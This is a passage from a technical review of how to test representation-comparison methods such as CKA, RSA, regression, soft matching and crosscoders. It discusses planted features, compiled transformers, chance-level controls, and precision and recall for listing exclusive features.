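Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them. They reason that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, whose weights are much simpler. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, since some methods might depend on properties that only real models have. Sparse autoencoders are a plausible example, because an uncompressed Tracr model has no overlapping features for them to separate. Failure on such a model would be a reason to examine the method more closely, but not enough to reject it.

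Most weights and activations in Tracr models are zero. To make the models more realistic, Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs, using strict interchange intervention training. Each attention head or MLP in the compiled model has a counterpart in the new one. During training, the researchers swapped activations in both models and penalised the new model if its output differed from the compiled model's. They also swapped activations in the new model's components that had no counterpart, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components influenced the output.

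InterpBench now contains 86 such models. All but one follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and the last follows a circuit that researchers had proposed for a language task in GPT-2. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than like those of a Tracr model. A tool that searches for circuits also behaved more like it does on ordinary models when run on these models than when run on Tracr's. The known circuits may be imperfect, though, because some components outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them.

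The greater realism has a drawback for comparing features. Training fixes which head or MLP carries out a step, but not the direction in which it stores the result. Someone who trained two such models around programs 1 and 2 would know that both calculate `is_x` in a particular MLP, but would have to find the direction that represents it in each model. Each model also performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on these models because they contain so few features.

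In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple programs from small trained transformers that could handle inputs longer than those in training. This makes compiled models less artificial as stand-ins for small models on algorithmic tasks, but it doesn't cover language models.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories and allowed only a few MLP neurons to be active at a time. In their main model, 8 neurons are active per layer, and each adds a known vector to the output, so the researchers can check whether a dictionary recovers those vectors. They released 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels. However, training determined what each neuron responds to, so nobody knows in advance which features two of these models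 share, and the models can't replace a pair built with known shared features.

### A comparison method tested on compiled programs

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests a comparison method on models derived from compiled programs. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates without sorting. For each program, they used the training technique from InterpBench to make 100 variants with different sizes and weights.

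The paper's congruity score measures whether a model's activations are closer to those of another variant of its own program than to those of a model running a different program. Closeness is how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other. Congruity is 0 if the variant of the same program is always closer and 1 if the two models are equally likely to be closer.

Models of the same program had high congruity. The average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and non-sorting programs. The method therefore detected the shared sorting step without any information about the programs.

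A congruity of 0.01 doesn't mean that two models share only 1% of their features. All 600 models calculate nearly the same final answer, so even the most different programs share at least that. One non-sorting program and three sorting programs also end by checking that all elements of a list are equal, although the non-sorting program checks a different list. Congruity compares whole algorithms, and Sun and Toneva didn't test whether it could identify an individual shared variable.

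No one appears to have published a test of CKA alone, dictionary matching or crosscoders on pairs of compiled models. The CKA scores given earlier for programs 1 and 2 were calculated, not measured in an experiment.

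## Setting controls and pass marks

Once a pair of models exists, the researcher has to decide what would count as success before running any comparison method. A similarity score of 0.6 or a list of 150 exclusive latents means little unless one knows what the method outputs when the right answer is obvious and what it would output by chance.

### Four control pairs

| Control | What the builder makes | Correct result |
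|---|---|---|
| Same features, different codes | Two models with all features in common but unrelated directions | Everything is shared |
| Disjoint features | Two models with no features in common | A score at chance level |
| Graded overlap | A series of pairs that share more and more features | Scores that rise in the same order |
| Self-comparison | One model with two separately trained dictionaries | No differences |

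The pair with different codes shows whether a method confuses what a model stores with how the model stores it. The independently drawn directions used by Liu and colleagues are suitable for this pair. A low score counts against a method only if the features are recoverable. In the networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the second layer's accuracy is the upper limit for any method that uses only the activations.

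In the disjoint pair, the two models' features must be active independently. If a feature of model A tends to be active together with a feature of model B, one model's activations carry information about the other's, and a score above chance is correct.

For the graded series, the builder should keep the number of features per model constant. With 100 features in each model and an overlap ratio of 0.5, the models share 50 features and have 150 distinct features in total. Deleting features from one model would also lower the overlap, but it would make that model less compressed, and either change could affect the score. A harder version also varies compression. Liu and colleagues hold one model at three times the width that recovery requires and change the width of the other at each level of overlap. A score that measures shared features should still rank the pairs correctly, which CKA fails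 to do. If a method lists exclusive features, the length of the list should also match changes in the number planted.

In the self-comparison, every latent without a partner is an error. In the control by Shi and colleagues mentioned at the outset, about 6% of latents had no partner at a cosine of 0.7. On a model with 1,946 shared and 51 exclusive features, a method with that error rate would wrongly report about 117 shared features as exclusive. Even if it also found all 51 exclusive features, less than a third of its list would be right. A crosscoder has no second dictionary to compare, so the nearest equivalent is the pair with the same features in different codes, where any latent labelled exclusive is an error.

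### Finding the chance level

A method that matches latents to planted features by direction picks the best of many candidates, and the best match has a cosine well above zero even if all the candidates are random. With about 2,000 random candidates, that cosine is around 0.2 in 256 dimensions and around 0.4 in 64. In a model with 64 features and 8 neurons, the smallest size that Longon and colleagues trained, the best of 64 random candidates has a cosine of about 0.74, and roughly a quarter of the features would have a match above 0.8 by chance. Small toy models therefore make a method look better than it is. All of these figures are calculated rather than measured in experiments.

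*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* counts a feature as recovered if some latent has a cosine above 0.8 with it. Jiralerspong and Bricken justify this threshold by noting that it is more than 12 standard deviations above chance in 256 dimensions. That calculation covers a single random pair, but the method has thousands of chances to find a match. The threshold is still safe in 256 dimensions, where the best match by chance would have a cosine of only about 0.2, but it would not be safe in 8.

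A high threshold also prevents double counting. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as recovering both at a threshold of 0.7 but neither at 0.8. Even a latent that just meets the 0.8 threshold has 36% of its squared length perpendicular to the feature.

Matching by activity has a different chance level, which depends on the number of inputs and how rarely the latents are active. If two latents are each active on 5 of 10,000 inputs and coincide on one, their correlation is about 0.2. Among 2,000 unrelated candidates, a latent will have five such partners on average. Shuffling the order of the inputs for one model and repeating the matching shows how good the best matches are by chance.

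The same remedy works for similarity indices, whose chance level is often far from zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated models grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. For two models with 256 dimensions of equal variance and 1,024 inputs, the expected score works out at about 0.2. With 100,000 inputs it is below 0.003. For a score that measures what share of an input's 10 nearest neighbours two models agree on, chance is 10 divided by one less than the number of inputs, whatever the width.

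Gröger and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Calculate the score on the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model and recalculate the score, 200 times in all.
3. Sort the 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold, which unrelated models exceed at most 5% of the time.
4. Set scores below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest, so that a perfect score remains 1.

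If the threshold is 0.2, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. On synthetic data with no shared signal, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. The procedure detected planted signals more often as they grew stronger.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. This raises the chance level again, because two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs, any of which could score high by chance. To correct for this, researchers can apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the best score, repeat with new shuffles, and set the threshold from those best scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this correction for every alignment measure it tests.

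Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped inputs need restricted shuffles. In compiled transformers, the positions within one input form such a group because they depend on each other, so the researcher should shuffle whole inputs, not single positions. This keeps token positions aligned between the two models, so the chance level includes the similarity that comes from position alone.

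A score above the threshold shows only that the models have something in common. That is a sufficient test for the disjoint pair, but a weak pass mark for any other pair, because one frequent shared feature could push the score above the threshold.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Results for methods that list exclusive features need to include both recall and precision, because a method can raise either one while lowering the other. Recall is the share of planted exclusive features that the method finds, and precision is the share of the features it reports as exclusive that are correct.

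The test also needs a definition of finding a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken label a latent exclusive to model A if its relative decoder norm is above 0.8, and exclusive to model B if it is below 0.2. Their formula counts a feature as recovered if any latent points in its direction, so an exclusive feature could pass even if that latent is labelled shared. A stricter test requires the same latent to have both the right direction and the right label.

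Exclusive features are rare in most test pairs, so mislabelling even a small fraction of the shared features severely limits precision. With 102 exclusive and 1,946 shared features, a method that finds every exclusive feature and mislabels 2% of the shared ones reports 102 features correctly and about 39 wrongly, for a precision of about 72%. If it finds only half of the exclusive features at the same error rate, precision drops to about 57%. To reach 95% precision with perfect recall, it could mislabel no more than 5 shared features. A method that labelled everything exclusive would have a precision of 5%. These figures are again calculated rather than measured, and they assume one latent per feature.

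Readers can miss the problem because "false positive rate" has two meanings. In statistics it usually means the share of truly shared features that a method calls exclusive, which here is 2%. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead divide by the number of latents labelled exclusive, which gives 28% for the same result. Anyone comparing rates from two papers has to check which denominator each one uses.

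They also distinguish two kinds of false positive among latents labelled exclusive. Some match a shared feature, and others match no planted feature. They suggest the second kind may be easier to catch in a real model, because a written description of such a latent would predict its activity poorly. The two kinds are worth counting separately, since a mislabelled shared feature could lead an auditor to investigate a difference that doesn't exist.

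If one exclusive feature splits across ten latents that all match it, counting latents gives ten correct reports, though the method has found only one feature. Counting each feature once avoids inflating precision.

The right balance between precision and recall depends on what the list is for. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should favour recall, because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. This holds only if someone can check the whole list. In this example, an auditor with time to check 200 latents could accept a precision of about 50%, but not 5%. It is therefore reasonable to set the pass mark by fixing the length of the list and then requiring the highest recall within it.

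### Baselines, seeds and sweeps

Replacing a model's neurons with the latents of a sparse autoencoder increases the number of units and makes each one active less often. Either change can alter a matching score even if the autoencoder has recovered no features. Longon and colleagues control for this with autoencoders of the same design that keep their random starting weights. They match the untrained latents of one model to the trained latents of the other. Only the part of a score above this baseline is evidence that the trained autoencoders recovered features.

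They calculate scores on the 20% of the data held out from the autoencoders' training and delete latents that never activate on it. Deleting dead latents is reasonable, but it can also remove evidence of failure, since a missed feature may leave a dead latent. The results should therefore include the number of deleted latents.

Each test needs several runs, because the planted directions, the sampled data and the dictionary's starting weights are all random. Jiralerspong and Bricken average over five random seeds. With 102 exclusive features and a recall near 50%, the standard error of one run is about 5 percentage points if the method finds each feature independently. Five runs with newly drawn features reduce it to about 2 points. Training five dictionaries on one pair of models doesn't reduce it that much, because all five are tested on the same features. Testing different methods on the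 same pairs makes the comparison between them less noisy.

Dictionary size needs a sweep because nobody knows how many features a real model has. The sweep by Jiralerspong and Bricken includes dictionaries with fewer latents than planted features, which they consider closest to real conditions. Model width also needs a sweep. Liu and colleagues express it as a multiple of the width that the compressed-sensing rule requires. If a method fails below a multiple of 1, the task may be impossible, but a failure well above 1 suggests a problem with the method.

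A sweep can also mislead if the researcher reports only the best setting. In the crosscoder tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken tuned one rival design by trying four values of a setting and keeping the value that recovered the most planted features. This gave the rival its best chance, but nobody could tune it that way on a real model. It is fairer to choose settings using a measure that doesn't require knowing the planted features, such as reconstruction error, or to tune on one set of pairs and test on another.

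### How earlier tests of similarity indices defined success

Before researchers used planted features to test similarity indices, they judged an index by whether it agreed with differences in behaviour or training. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) required an index to ignore unimportant changes, such as a different random start, and to respond to important ones, such as deleting directions that a classifier needs. It counted a change as detectable if the change moved the index further than retraining from another seed did, much as a self-comparison sets the level of error for dictionaries.

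CKA failed the second requirement. In the last layer of the language model BERT, CKA did not change detectably until 97% of the principal components, the directions ranked by variance, had been deleted. By then the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. An index based on canonical correlations failed the first requirement, because a new random seed changed it more than a large difference in depth did.

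The seed requirement was too simple, because some differences between seeds matter. Copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed ranged from 0 to nearly 60% accuracy on a set of unusual test sentences. Ding and colleagues therefore switched to rank correlation, where a good index should give larger distances between models whose accuracy differs more. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures what remains after rotating one set of activations onto the other, performed most consistently. No index achieved a high correlation on a "challenge set" of models with different training seeds.

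*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and 14 architectures. Two of its six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three group models by how they were trained, for example on true or random labels, and require the measure to rate models within a group as more similar than models from different groups. The last requires it to rate neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones. No measure did well throughout. CKA, for example, ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks.

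For the group tests, ReSi reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a score picks out pairs from the same group across all thresholds. Its chance level depends on the number of groups. With two groups of five models, 20 of the 45 pairs come from the same group, so random scores would give about 0.44. With five such groups, they would give about 0.17.

One ReSi test comes close to planting a feature. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the training data that indicated the label, and varied how reliable the clues were. But they acknowledge they can't fully control what the models learn. They suggest grounding future tests in the features that sparse autoencoders find, which would make the benchmark depend on another method that needs testing.

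Most later work still tests whether an index separates groups of models. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) takes the average similarity within model families and the average between them, and scores an index by their difference divided by their sum. This ratio depends on the chance level. Averages of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.27, but if chance adds 0.2 to both, the ratio falls to 0.20 although the gap is unchanged. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also favors indices that separate families, but acknowledges that this criterion rests on human intuition, since models from different families sometimes converge. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) still uses ReSi to compare its new measures with 24 existing ones.

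## Testing similarity indices on raw activations

Similarity indices are the easiest comparison methods to test because they need little or no training. For many planted pairs, one can work out the score on paper and then check it in a simulation.

### How four common indices work

In RSA, the researcher measures how similar every pair of inputs is in model A, for example by taking the inner product of their activation vectors. With 1,000 inputs, this gives a 1,000-by-1,000 table. The researcher makes the same table for model B and calculates the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair of inputs once and leaving out the diagonal. Some versions use distances instead of inner products, or compare ranks instead of values.

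Linear CKA uses the same kind of table, calculated after subtracting each neuron's average activation. If K_a and K_b are the tables for the two models, then

CKA = Σ K_a(i, j) K_b(i, j) / √(Σ K_a(i, j)² × Σ K_b(i, j)²),

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs i and j. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one model's activations or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that standardized versions of RSA and CKA agree for models that are nearly identical, but need not agree for models that are less alike.

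Linear regression finds the matrix that best predicts model B's activations from model A's. The score is R², the share of the variance in B's activations that the prediction explains. Regression can undo any rotation of the activations and, unlike RSA and CKA, any stretching or shearing. Predicting B from A may give a different score from predicting A from B.

Soft matching compares individual neurons. It calculates the correlation between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, then pairs the neurons to maximize the average correlation. If both models have the same number of neurons, each neuron gets one partner. If A has two neurons and B has four, each neuron in A is shared between two in B. Rotating the activations changes this score because it changes what each neuron responds to.

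### Why RSA and CKA depend on the code

Liu and colleagues derive the values that RSA and CKA approach for planted features as the number of inputs grows. They assume the features are white, meaning uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each model multiplies the same list of feature values, z, by its own matrix of feature directions, A_a or A_b.

The derivation for RSA takes three steps:

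1. Within model A, the inner product between the activations for inputs i and j is z_iᵀ G_a z_j, where G_a = A_aᵀA_a is the Gram matrix of the feature directions. The same holds for model B with G_b.
2. To correlate the two tables, one multiplies their entries for each pair of inputs and averages the products. Because the features are white, the average of z_j z_jᵀ over many inputs is the identity matrix. What remains is the average of z_iᵀ G_a G_b z_i, which equals Tr(G_a G_b), the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices.
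3. Dividing by the spread of each table gives Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²)).

This is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. CKA converges to the same value.

The formula no longer contains the feature values. The score still depends on which features a model represents, because a missing feature has a row and column of zeros in the Gram matrix. But it also depends on the overlaps between feature directions, so it measures the model's code together with its content.

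The formula assumes white features, but it also works for features with variances other than 1 if one first multiplies each feature's direction by its standard deviation. A feature's own contribution to Tr(G_a G_b) is then proportional to the square of its variance. A feature with a tenth of another's variance therefore contributes a hundredth as much, even if both models store it perfectly.

### Identical features with a score of 0.09

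If the two models draw their feature directions independently, with normally distributed entries, the formula gives an expected cosine of about m / (m + n + 1) for n features in m dimensions. Two models that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions therefore score 100 / 1,101, or about 0.09.

Interference between features lowers the measured similarity, as the Gram matrices show. Each diagonal entry is a feature's squared length, about 100 in both models. The 999,000 off-diagonal entries measure interference and are typically only about 10 above or below zero, but their squares add up to about 100 million, compared with 10 million for the diagonal. Interference therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of each matrix's sum of squares, and it is unrelated between the two models.

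Two models can score 0.09 even when both retain all the features. By the compressed-sensing rule introduced earlier, 100 dimensions are roughly enough to recover 1,000 features if no more than 25 are active at once. Sparser features can fit into fewer dimensions, which lowers the score further. At the width the rule requires, the formula gives about 0.15 for 64 active features and 0.01 for 2.

For regression, the appendix by Liu and colleagues gives the best prediction matrix as W = A_b A_aᵀ(A_a A_aᵀ)⁻¹ and the score as

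R² = 1 − ‖A_b − W A_a‖² / ‖A_b‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries. Each neuron in B has a list of n weights, one for each feature. Regression can reproduce only the part of that list that is a combination of the lists for A's neurons. If A has m neurons and n features, this part makes up a fraction m/n of a random list, on average. The expected R² is therefore m/n, or 0.10 in the example.

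| Dimensions in each model | RSA and linear CKA | Regression R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The table gives the calculated scores for two models with the same 1,000 features and independent directions. A perfect measure of shared features would give 1 in every row.

The regression score depends on the width of the model used to make the prediction, not the width of the model being predicted. If A has 300 dimensions and B has 100, predicting B from A gives about 0.30 and predicting A from B gives about 0.10. A researcher who reports only the first direction could make the pair look three times as similar as one who reports only the second.

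Liu and colleagues checked their predictions by simulating 200 pairs of random codes at each width, using 1,000 features and 16,384 inputs, with between 2 and 64 features active at a time. The scores for all three indices closely matched the formulas. To make the features sparse, the researchers drew a value between 0 and 1 for each and kept only the largest few. Even with 64 kept out of 1,000, nearly all the remaining values are above 0.9, so the features are practically either on or off. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about features that are often weakly active.

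The number of inputs matters because these scores are so low. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated models with 100 dimensions of equal variance would also have a CKA of about 0.09. Regression would appear to explain about 10% of the variance if the researcher tested it on the inputs used to fit it. With 16,384 inputs, the chance level for CKA falls below 0.01.

Independent directions are a worst case, but the problem persists with learned directions. In the pairs of small networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the regression fit between raw activations also worsened as compression increased.

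### Low scores without compression

When the models have as many dimensions as features, neither has to compress anything, and regression gives a perfect score because a random square matrix almost always has an inverse. CKA is still only about 0.5, because random directions overlap even when there is room for them all to be at right angles, and each model has its own pattern of overlaps.

For example, suppose two models share two features in two dimensions. The feature directions all have length 1, and they are at right angles in model A and 60° apart in model B. The off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are 0 in A and ½ in B, which gives a CKA of about 0.89, even though a linear map converts each model's activations exactly into the other's.

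A low CKA with a high regression score suggests that the models represent much the same information with different geometry. If both scores are low, compression could be the cause, or the models could have few features in common.

Nonlinear codes can have the same problem. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies four neurons that together represent a position on a circle. Their response ranges are evenly spaced, and each covers half the circle. Rotating all four ranges by the same angle doesn't change how well the neurons represent the circle as a whole, and a linear readout can recover the position exactly after any such rotation.

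With four test positions a quarter-circle apart, there is an angle at which each position activates a single neuron, so the inner product between any two positions is 0. After a 45° turn, each position activates two neurons equally and shares one with each neighbour, so the inner product between neighbours rises to ½. Linear CKA between the two versions is about 0.82. RSA is undefined for this pair because the inner products between different positions are all zero at the first angle, and a constant can't be correlated with anything.

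More neurons make the effect smaller. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth derive a formula in which the inner product can vary by 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.1 with eight. But the effect returned in larger networks they trained, where all but four neurons fell silent or many neurons came to respond to the same range. In some of these networks, the response ranges kept drifting around the circle during training. An index could therefore show a difference between two snapshots of a network that represented the same thing equally well in both.

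### Partial overlap and inverted rankings

A low score for identical features would be tolerable if the scores still ranked pairs of models by how much they share. That depends on whether all the pairs are equally compressed.

Liu and colleagues didn't derive a simple formula for partial overlap, but one follows from their assumptions. Suppose each model has l features in m dimensions, and a fraction u of its features is shared. The exclusive features have zeros in the other model's Gram matrix and contribute nothing to the sum of products. The overlaps between shared features are independent in the two models and cancel on average. Only the diagonal entries for the u × l shared features remain, so the expected score is

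CKA ≈ u × m / (m + l + 1).

At a fixed width and number of features, the score is proportional to the overlap and ranks the pairs correctly. Two models with 1,000 features each in 300 dimensions score about 0.23 if they share everything and 0.12 if they share half. A researcher who knew the score for full overlap could divide 0.12 by 0.23 to recover the overlap of one-half. But this requires knowing how many features each model has and how the two codes are related, which nobody knows for real models.

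The ranking can reverse when compression differs between pairs. Two models that share all 1,000 features in 100 dimensions score 0.09, less than the 0.12 for two models that share half their features in 300 dimensions. By the formula, any pair in 300 dimensions that shares more than about 39% of its features outscores the fully shared pair in 100 dimensions.

The same reasoning gives an R² of about u × m/l for regression, as long as the models have no more dimensions than features. The scores for these two pairs are 0.10 and 0.15, so the ranking reverses here too. Without compression, R² equals the overlap exactly. Regression is therefore a good measure of shared features in uncompressed planted pairs if the features are uncorrelated and contribute equally to the variance.

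Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations of CKA, which covered overlaps between 0.7 and 1. When 5% of a model's features are active at once, model A has about 450 dimensions, three times the width that recovery requires. Adapting the formula to unequal widths gives a score of about 0.20 for full overlap when model B has 150 dimensions, and about 0.22 for 70% overlap when model B has 450. The pairs with less overlap scored higher, although both models in every pair had enough dimensions for recovery under the rule.

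If every pair in a graded series had the same width, CKA and regression would both pass the test.

### Matching single neurons

Soft matching has the additional problem of requiring the models to divide their features among neurons in the same way. Longon and colleagues work out how much a mismatch lowers the correlation in a simple case, where each neuron in model A responds to one feature and each neuron in model B mixes n features with equal weights. If the features are white, the correlation between a neuron in B and the A neuron for one of its features is 1/√n. That is about 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten.

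The score also falls when both models mix the same number of features but group them differently. Suppose each neuron in A responds to two features, grouped as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the neurons in B respond to (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Each neuron then shares only one feature with its best match in the other model. With equal weights, the correlation between the two neurons is ½, although both models contain every feature.

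The loss is much larger for models in superposition with independent codes. With 1,000 features spread over 100 neurons, each neuron is a mixture of all 1,000 features, and even the best pairing of neurons has an average correlation below 0.1.

This failure can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a rotated two-feature code. Comparing it with an unrotated copy gives a matching score of 0.71, while RSA, CKA and regression all give 1.

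Longon and colleagues write that the soft matching score reaches 1 if the neurons' weights match apart from their order and sign. But their formula uses signed correlations, so a neuron with the same activity but the opposite sign would count as −1. Anyone applying soft matching to activations that can be negative has to decide whether to use absolute correlations. The choice doesn't matter for perfect matches in the paper's toy models, where a ReLU prevents negative activations.

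Soft matching is still reasonable for testing whether individual neurons play the same role in two models. For testing shared features, it makes sense only if there is reason to think both models assign features to neurons in the same way. Longon and colleagues propose running a sparse autoencoder first and matching its latents instead of the neurons.

### Bias towards simple features

So far, all features have contributed equally to the activations. In trained networks, some features take up far more of the variance than others, even when the network has learned them equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measured this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by planting features of unequal difficulty.

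In their first experiment, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues gave a small network 32 binary inputs and trained it to compute two features of them. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise. The trained network computed both features perfectly on examples it hadn't seen. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature about 5%.

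The network still used the hard feature. When the researchers shifted the activations along that feature's direction, they could flip the network's output for it without changing the output for the easy feature. But a simplified view of the activations would miss the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's output was still always correct for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature.

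Suppose that model A contains only these two features, and that the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. The Gram-matrix formula then gives A an RSA or CKA score of about 0.995 with a model that contains only the easy feature, but 0.10 with a model that contains only the hard feature, even though each model shares one of A's two features.

Regression results depend on which model predicts the other. The easy-only model explains 91% of the variance in A and the hard-only model explains 9%, but A predicts each single-feature model perfectly. A test of whether a large model contains everything in a small one should therefore predict the small one from the large one.

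Trained networks show the same pattern. In experiments described in *Representation biases*, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar under RSA to networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues also found that, in some comparisons, two networks computing the same kind of hard feature looked less similar to each other than either did to a network computing only easy features. They used Euclidean distances for RSA, but cosine distances gave similar results.

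Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To find out whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Two networks that use different methods share the final feature but not the intermediate ones. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted activity for every combination of its inputs, the gap disappeared. A low score between networks that use different methods is therefore partly correct, because their intermediate features differ. Someone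 who planted only the final feature would mistake the low score for a failure of the index.

The bias doesn't always favor the simpler feature. In one set of image experiments, standard convolutional networks and residual networks, whose layers add to their inputs instead of replacing them, both learned color first. The standard networks also represented color most strongly, but the residual networks represented shape most strongly. The builder therefore has to measure each planted feature's share of the variance by regressing the activations on that feature's values. If the shares are very unequal, the score mostly reflects the few features with the largest shares.

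A control from neuroscience can fail for the same reason. Researchers often compare a model with one brain and treat the similarity between two brains as the highest score they can expect. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out that this ceiling could be too low, because two systems may represent the same hard features in incompatible ways. In one of their comparisons, networks trained on several hard features matched a network trained on several easy ones better than they matched each other. A planted pair has the same problem if the builder treats the score between two training seeds as the best possible result.

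Other simulations show how strongly shared background activity can affect RSA. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), RSA soon stopped rising as task-relevant similarity increased, because correlations unrelated to the task dominated the score. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) comes closer to a planted-feature test, with two simulated brain areas whose relationships to the stimuli and to each other are known. RSA scores stayed flat when the researchers changed how similarly the areas responded to one set of stimulus properties, and also when they changed how much both areas responded to other properties.

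RSA doesn't always miss the feature of interest. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to report one property of an image, such as its shape or texture. RSA scores depended most on the property a network was trained to report, even when another property was fairly strongly correlated with it. The feature of interest was prominent in these networks because they were trained to report it.

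### High scores for different features

An index can also give a high score to models that use different features. The Gram-matrix result rules this out only because it assumes uncorrelated features. Suppose model A contains a single feature, model B contains a different one, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9 on the test inputs. CKA and regression both give 0.81, the square of the correlation, although the models share no features.

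Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built this kind of confusion into image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary pictures from ten categories and others on the same pictures with one added pixel whose position revealed the category. The first network ignored the pixel, while the others relied on it completely, classifying perfectly with it and performing near chance without it.

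The researchers then varied the layout of the ten pixel positions. In one version, two positions were close together if the ordinary network represented the corresponding categories similarly. In the others, the distances between positions were either unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed, so that similar categories had positions far apart. On pictures with the pixel, RSA between the ordinary network and the network trained on the matching layout was about as high as between two ordinary networks, but it was much lower for the other layouts. On pictures without the pixel, all the scores were low.

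The two networks should score as somewhat similar on pictures with the pixel, because both represent the category, one from the object and the other from the pixel. But the arrangement of the pixels accounted for the gap between the highest and lowest scores, even though the pixel networks all relied on the same kind of cue and none could classify an ordinary picture. Regression would probably have missed the difference between the layouts, since a linear map can usually rearrange ten clusters into another pattern.

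Dujmović and colleagues call the false match a mimic effect, and the dependence on test inputs a modulation effect. They show both in a simpler case with two fixed mathematical transformations, one based on the distance between inputs and the other on the angle between them. For one set of artificial objects, distance and angle rise and fall together, and the transformations produce almost the same table of similarities. For another set from the same population, the transformations produce different tables.

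The researchers placed the pixels deliberately to match the first network, and a reader could object that such a match is unlikely to happen by accident. They answer that real categories form hierarchies. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, color and texture, and differ from ships and airplanes in all three. A network that relies on texture could therefore produce much the same table as one that relies on shape. A later workshop paper on the same problem, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, recommends changing the images to remove such confounds before comparing systems.

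Builders of planted pairs can do this directly by sampling the features independently. They can also score the same two models on several sets of inputs with different correlations between features. If the score changes a lot, it depends heavily on the inputs.

### The question the indices do answer

Liu and colleagues argue that RSA, CKA and regression correctly measure "linear similarity in activity coordinates", which is different from measuring which features two models share. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance were not designed to show that two systems use the same mechanism.

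One can train a linear readout on each model to predict random target values for the test inputs, then compare the two models' predictions. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity measures are equivalent to the average similarity of these predictions over many sets of targets, with different limits on the size of the readout's weights. Overlap between feature directions changes what a linear readout can easily separate, so these measures should respond to it.

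This reply explains the score of 0.09, because linear readouts on two heavily compressed models do behave differently, even if a nonlinear method could recover the same features from both. It gives less support for reading a high score as evidence of a common mechanism, because *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* describes systems built so that their scores on the usual indices match while their neurons are organised differently.

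Other definitions of similarity don't depend on geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Under this definition, the two models with a CKA of 0.09 are perfectly similar if every feature can be recovered exactly from both. But the definition would also treat a feature that is easy to recover as equivalent to one that is hard to recover.

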